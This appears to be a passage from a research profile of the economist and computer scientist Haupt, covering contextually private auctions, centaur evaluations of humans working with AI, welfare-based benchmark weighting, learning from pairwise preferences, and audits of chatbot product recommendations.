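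Under the formal definition in *Contextually Private Mechanisms* (Haupt and Hitzig, 2021), the procedure violates a participant's privacy if it distinguishes between two values they might have had, even though both would have led to the same outcome given everyone else's values.

In a falling-price auction, the price starts high and drops until somebody accepts it. If the bids are 10, 7 and 4, the bidder at 10 accepts first, pays 10, and the auction ends. The auctioneer learns only that the other two bids were below 10, and needs to know this because a higher bid would have won.

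Under a second-price rule, the same bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, which is 7. The auctioneer needs to know that bid exactly, but only needs to know that the highest bid is at least 7 and the lowest is at most 7. The usual ways of running the auction reveal more than this about the bids.

| Auction | Learned about the 10 | Learned about the 7 | Learned about the 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
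| Falling price, winner pays own bid | Exact bid | Below 10 | Below 10 |
| Sealed bids, second-price rule | Exact bid | Exact bid | Exact bid |
| Rising price, second-price rule | At least 7 | Exact bid | Exact bid |

A better order of questions can help, but no order avoids violations in every case if the auctioneer has to question bidders one at a time. Suppose the bids are 10, 7 and 7. The price would still be 7 if one of the lower bidders had bid 4 instead, but it would be 4 if both had. The auctioneer therefore has to ask one of them whether they bid at least 7, and if the other also bid 7, the first answer did not affect the price.

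Haupt and Hitzig proved that a violation always occurs when several people could change the outcome together but none could alone. Few common rules avoid such situations. In a vote that passes 4 to 1, no single voter could have changed the result, but two could have. If two people each prefer their own house to the other's, neither could cause a swap by changing their mind alone, because a swap needs both. Stable ways of matching students to schools also lead to violations, as do efficient auctions with many buyers and sellers. One rule that avoids violations is serial dictatorship, in which people take turns choosing an item and reveal only their favourite among those left.

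A trusted third party could keep bids private by collecting them and announcing only the result, and cryptography can sometimes do the same. Haupt and Hitzig mostly set these solutions aside because participants have to trust or understand them. They mention a survey in which only 61% of WhatsApp users believed their messages were encrypted end to end. By contrast, when an auctioneer asks bidders one at a time, a bidder can tell what the auctioneer knows about them just by remembering their own answers.

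Since full contextual privacy is rare, they also define a weaker version. A procedure is *maximally contextually private* if no other procedure for the same rule avoids some of its violations without adding new ones. They found two new procedures that meet this standard for the second-price rule. In the "ascending-join" auction, only two bidders take part at a time as the price rises. When one drops out, the next in line is asked to join at the current price. If the bidders at 10 and 7 go first, the bidder at 4 is asked to join only when the price has reached 7, and declining reveals only that their bid is below 7. But if the bidder at 4 is one of the first two, they drop out at 4 and the auctioneer learns their exact bid. The other procedure starts from a high price and works down. It protects the losers but usually exposes how much the winner would have paid.

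Neither is better in general, so the designer has to decide whose privacy matters most and question those people as late as possible. A government selling licences might want to protect the winner. In slides for their talk *Contextually Private Mechanisms*, Haupt and Hitzig (2024) quote an account of a New Zealand auction in which a firm bid NZ$100,000 but paid the second-highest bid of NZ$6, which embarrassed the government. Advertisers who bid against each other every day may care more about their losing bids. Texas and other states alleged in a lawsuit that Google used advertisers' past bids to set individual minimum prices for them.

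The definition covers only what the auctioneer learns, but bidders may also want to hide information from each other. Gao and Tang (2025) showed in *Private From Whom?* that, among the procedures they study, revealing less to bidders requires revealing more to the auctioneer. No alternative to the ascending-join auction reveals less to both, so it also does well by their standard. They also found that a sealed-bid second-price auction does not meet that standard.

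### The short chapters and the evidence from real platforms

One of the two short chapters is about the design of generative models, AI systems that produce text or images. The other proposes asking people which of their past choices they regret, and presents a tool for collecting the answers. The answers could supply the information about enjoyment that viewing time lacks. People may misremember or give the answer that sounds respectable, but these errors are probably different from those in a viewing history, so comparing the answers with the history could be informative.

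Contextual privacy would allow a recommendation system to ask such questions if the answers changed what it recommended. But recommendations also depend on statistics about the whole population, which some users have to supply. According to the thesis, algorithms can protect users whom they question late and whose answers they leave out of the statistics, but early users would have to give up more privacy to make this possible.

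The results on noise suggest that more behavioural data will not necessarily reveal what people want. ε-Greedy can run forever and still avoid a good option, because its choices determine what data it gets. In the two-group model, adding users does not help the minority unless the signal about each user becomes more accurate.

These are theorems about simple models, and the main chapters offer little evidence of how large the effects are on real platforms. Haupt and Narayanan tested their results in simulations, and the TikTok survey records what users say they do. A platform could learn more by showing a small random sample of users content that its algorithm has stopped recommending and asking whether they liked it. If they liked it as much as the usual recommendations, the algorithm probably dropped it because of noisy feedback rather than a lack of interest.

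## Work at Stanford on evaluation, preferences and chatbot audits

Haupt went to Stanford as a postdoctoral fellow at the Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and the Digital Economy Lab, with a joint position in the economics and computer science departments. According to Foresight Institute, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo advised Haupt. Brynjolfsson directs the Digital Economy Lab and was among the first researchers to measure what information technology contributes to productivity. Koyejo leads Stanford Trustworthy AI Research, which Haupt also joined.

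Haupt's exact start date at Stanford is unclear. A Stanford HAI profile from the last year of the doctorate gives fall 2024 as the planned date, but the thesis is from February 2025. Haupt was writing for HAI by that July. Haupt moved to Schmidt Sciences in 2026, probably after May, when a new paper still listed Stanford as his affiliation. The advertisement for the post, *AI Institute Fellow in Residence*, describes 12 to 18 months divided between research and work for the AI Institute, such as exploring new grant programmes. Haupt's 2026–27 Harvard fellowship is in the Technology and Human Rights Program of the Carr-Ryan Center, the Kennedy School's human rights centre.

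### Centaur evaluations

Developers compare AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In most benchmarks, a model answers questions with no person involved. In the position paper *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* (2025), Haupt and Brynjolfsson argue that researchers should use *centaur evaluations* more. These tests score a person and an AI system solving a task together. In chess, a "centaur" is a human player teamed with a chess program. The "imitation game" in the title is Alan Turing's 1950 test, which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell it from a person.

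They start from the claim that benchmarks direct research. Developers try to raise the scores used to compare them, so if those scores measure how well a model does a person's job on its own, models will get better at replacing people. "We self-inflict automation on our society unnecessarily," Haupt told the Stanford lab. Brynjolfsson had already argued in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that workers lose bargaining power when a machine can replace them but keep it when the machine makes them more productive.

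A test without people can measure only indirectly whether a system is helpful or understandable, because that depends on the person using it. Tests with people can also be harder and more realistic than exam questions, on which the best models soon get nearly full marks.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, a web page on the project, describes how to set up such a test. The designer decides who takes part and with what training, what the person and the model can each see and do, and how to score the result. The score for model *i* is

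Y = fᵢ(K, L),

where *K* is the computing budget and *L* is the minutes of human time. Setting *K* to zero gives the score of a person alone, and setting *L* to zero gives the score of the AI alone.

Suppose many people each have 30 minutes to write a report, and those without AI score 50 out of 100 on average. Three models might produce these invented results.

| Model | AI alone | Person with AI | Person's gain from the AI | AI's gain from the person |
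|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 72 | 22 | 2 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 85 | 85 | 35 | 0 |

If only A and B exist, an ordinary benchmark ranks A first and a centaur evaluation ranks B first, which is the change Haupt and Brynjolfsson want. But C beats both on the team score even though the person contributes nothing, so a developer can do well in a centaur evaluation by automating the whole task. Rewarding the gain in the last column instead would not solve this, because a developer could increase it by making the model worse on its own. Reporting all the columns, as the lab recommends, at least shows which kind of system has won.

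Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues tested whether the models that work best alone are also the best assistants in *CentaurBench* (2026). On seven work tasks, each model either did the task itself or wrote advice for a weaker model, which then did it. A panel of language models compared the results blind. On five of the seven tasks, the model that did best alone was not the best assistant. On three, the weaker model did better without advice than with advice from any of the assistants. This is good evidence that working alone and assisting are different abilities. However, the advice went to a language model, and a person might have ignored bad advice or asked a follow-up question.

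*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 experienced programmers on coding tasks with and without AI help, and also gave such tasks to five models. The models alone passed 0.67% of the time, the people alone 18.89%, and the people with AI 31.11%. But the researchers designed the tasks to need both partners. They rejected any type of task that a baseline model solved more than 5% of the time or that another leading model solved more than 10% of the time, and they added tedious work and time pressure to make the tasks hard for people alone. The results show that such tasks existed in 2025, but they don't show that such tasks were common. Coding agents have improved a lot since then, so some of these tasks may no longer need a person.

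Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone reviewed 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses tended to come on tasks where the AI alone was better than people, while teams tended to gain on tasks where people were better. Chess programs also improved until human partners no longer helped. If the AI does better alone, a centaur evaluation can still measure how much the person lowers performance, but it would be odd to use the team's score to choose a system that will run without human help.

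Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) make a similar case in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, though they accept that a self-driving car needs thorough testing on its own. They also point out that safety researchers already run something like centaur evaluations when they test whether a model could help a person design a biological weapon, a risk that testing the model alone could greatly underestimate. Haupt and Brynjolfsson mainly want human work to remain valuable, whereas Kulveit and colleagues also hope that testing people and AI together will encourage developers to build systems that ask questions, admit uncertainty and help people learn.

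The most serious practical problem is cost, which rises when scores vary more between people. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points across people, and a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a real 5-point difference between two models. The study needs about 250 people per model. If everyone uses both models and their two scores have a correlation of 0.8, about 50 people in total are enough. Kulveit and colleagues recommend designs of this kind, but people may learn from the first task, and some are much better than others at working with AI. The developer may also release a newer model before the study is finished.

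Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose testing every version of a model alone, using simulated people to try out ways of working together, and saving real participants for systems close to release. Simulated people cost less, but they probably don't get tired, make mistakes or differ from each other as real people do. For a first study, they suggest giving programmers real problems from open-source projects and testing their unaided skills before and after, to find out whether an assistant that improves their work also leaves them less able to work without it.

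Other researchers have borrowed the idea more loosely. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which cites Haupt and Brynjolfsson, is a benchmark built from 322 paid jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork. Freelancers write 5 to 20 criteria for each job and grade the submissions, which can come from an AI alone or from an AI and a person together. Only the joint submissions make it a centaur evaluation, though human grading may make a test more realistic. The Stanford lab says its own centaur evaluations are still in preparation.

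### How much each test question should count

Haupt returned to the influence of benchmarks with a mathematical model. Most benchmarks average the scores on all their questions, giving each the same weight. In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) asked what weights a designer should choose if AI companies respond to those weights.

With a single question, the designer picks a weight *v*, and the company then works to raise its weighted score. Let *w* be the value to society of a one-point improvement, *x* how easily effort improves the result, *s* the random variation in the result, and *r* the company's dislike of risk. The company's effort raises the result by *xv*. After subtracting the costs of effort and risk, the total benefit is

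wxv − ½xv² − ½rsv²,

which is largest when

v = xw / (x + rs).

Suppose two questions are equally valuable, with *w* = 1, and each is considered separately. For the first, *x* is 3 and *rs* is 1, so the best weight is 0.75. For the second, *x* is 1 and *rs* is 3, so the best weight is 0.25. The skill tested by the second question matters just as much to society, but paying for progress on it mostly exposes the company to luck. With many questions, the formula uses matrices because the same training can improve several results at once.

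The researchers then estimated all three ingredients for standard tests of language models. They estimated social value from a survey that asked 1,500 workers which tasks they wanted AI to automate and where they wanted to keep people involved. A language model matched each test question to five kinds of work activity. Few questions involved activities that workers wanted AI to improve, and the mathematics tests scored particularly low on this measure. For about half of the questions, the cheapest way to raise the score was to train the model on example answers. Reinforcement learning was cheapest for a third, and more initial training on large amounts of text was cheapest for 14%.

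Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that workers' wishes leave out consumers, science and safety. Mathematical ability, for example, could be very valuable to society even if few office workers ask for it. The measure of where AI should assist people is also doubtful, because a worker who wants human involvement in a task may not want AI involved at all. The models in the study had at most 4 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems, so the estimates of cost and noise may not apply to those larger systems.

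The larger uncertainty is whether benchmarks influence companies as much as the model assumes. Companies also care about what customers will pay for, and if customers want automation, a different leaderboard may not change much. Centaur evaluations would still help buyers choose a good assistant if they want one.

### Learning from pairwise choices

Haupt is also a co-author of a textbook, *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, which Foresight Institute lists as upcoming. Koyejo has taught a Stanford course with the same title. The subject is how to train systems on people's judgments when nobody can write a formula for what people want. People find it hard to score answers consistently out of 100, but they can usually say which of two answers they prefer.

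A standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. It gives each option *i* a score *sᵢ* and assumes that people choose *i* over *j* with probability

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))).

Suppose 100 people compare two chatbot answers, and 75 choose A over B. The odds are 3 to 1, so the best estimate of the difference in scores is ln 3, or 1.10. If 60 of them choose B over a third answer, C, then B is ahead of C by ln 1.5, or 0.41. A is therefore about 1.5 ahead of C, and the model predicts that about 82 of the 100 would choose A over C, although nobody has compared those two.

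Chatbot developers train a neural network to compute the score from the text, so that it can also score answers nobody has judged. Training reduces the sum of −ln P(chosen over rejected) over all comparisons. If the network gives the chosen answer 1.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the loss for that comparison is 0.47. Widening the gap from 0.5 to 1.5 lowers it to 0.20. The developers can then use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to give high-scoring answers.

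The method can go badly wrong when people disagree. Suppose 35 of the 100 people rank the answers A, B, C, another 40 rank them C, A, B, and 25 rank them B, C, A. Then 75 prefer A to B and 60 prefer B to C, as before, but only 35 prefer A to C, not 82. Asking everyone about all three pairs does not fix this. A wins 110 comparisons, C wins 105 and B wins 85, so A gets the highest score even though 65 people prefer C to A. Each person's tastes are consistent, but no single set of scores can represent them all.

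In *Convex Markov Games* (2024), Ian Gemp, Haupt and colleagues studied agents whose goals depend on their overall pattern of behaviour and can't be scored one action at a time, such as imitating an expert or dividing their time evenly between two places. They proved that games between such agents still have Nash equilibria and used an algorithm to find approximate ones in small examples.

### Auditing chatbot recommendations

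As a 2026 Emerging Scholars Fellow at Stanford, mentored by Koyejo, Haupt planned to work with a German consumer protection organization to build tools for auditing chatbots' product recommendations. Such recommendations can influence what people buy, whether or not they match what those people want. The audit would vary the wording of the question, who is asking and the type of product, and look for answers that systematically favour certain companies or viewpoints. Stanford's project description does not name the organization or give any results.

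A chatbot can give customers different answers without being biased. A student and a parent of three should probably get different advice about insurance. It would be more suspicious if the chatbot recommended a different insurer because of a customer's spelling, or kept recommending one company over others with equally good policies. The auditor must therefore decide beforehand which facts about the customer should matter, and have some independent measure of which products are good.

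The auditor also has to rule out chance. Suppose a chatbot recommends one insurer in 6 of 20 answers to a formal question and in 9 of 20 answers to a casual one. A gap that large would often arise by chance. If the figures were 300 and 450 out of 1,000, the gap would almost certainly not be due to chance.

A separate audit, in which Haupt had no part, gives an idea of how much chance matters. For *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues took 117 questions about physical products from real chatbot conversations. They asked each question three times on the ChatGPT and Gemini websites, through the interfaces (APIs) that developers use to reach the two companies' models, and on Google Search, which sometimes shows an AI Overview above its results. They collected 1,536 responses.

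| | ChatGPT website | Gemini website | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a preference in the first person | 79% | 7% | 2% |
| Calls a product "best" | 73% | 43% | 48% |
| Overlap in products when asked again | 18% | 29% | 42% |

The first two rows cover only responses that recommended something. The overlap is the number of products that two answers share, divided by the number of different products across the two. Two lists of three products with one in common have an overlap of 20%, and ChatGPT's lists typically had less in common than that. The true figures are somewhat higher, because the researchers counted different names for the same phone as different products. Still, ChatGPT sounded the most certain and changed its recommendations the most.

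The websites and the APIs also cited different sources. When the researchers asked ChatGPT's website and API the same question at almost the same moment, the sites cited overlapped by only 12% on average. Part of this is ordinary variation, since the overlap was only 26% when they repeated a question on the website. But an auditor who used only the API, which is easier to automate, could easily misjudge what consumers see. This adds a practical difficulty to the debate about auditors' access to models, because even the outputs depend on where the auditor collects them.

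Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues did not test whether the chatbots favoured particular companies unfairly. They had no measure of product quality, and they used logged-out sessions with no history, so they could not see how advice changes with the customer. Haupt's project would address that second gap. The data may also become easier to get, because in August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits and gives researchers access to data. OpenAI expanded advertising in ChatGPT to 31 European markets in the same month, so consumer groups have more reason to check the chatbot's advice.

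### Public policy

In July 2025, Haupt co-wrote *Inside Trump's Ambitious AI Action Plan*, a commentary for Stanford HAI, with Caroline Meinhardt, Daniel Zhang, Jennifer King and Elena Cryst. The White House had just published the plan, which set out federal policy on AI development, infrastructure and international competition. HAI's summary of the commentary describes the administration as favouring "market-driven growth and light governance", unlike its predecessor. This describes the plan more than it judges it, and the commentary has five authors, so it is weak evidence of Haupt's own politics.

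Haupt is more direct about policy in research papers. The paper on benchmark weights is openly "pro-worker", and Haupt and Brynjolfsson want AI developers to aim for systems that assist people instead of replacing them. These views concern work and how to test AI, and do not imply any particular view of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.
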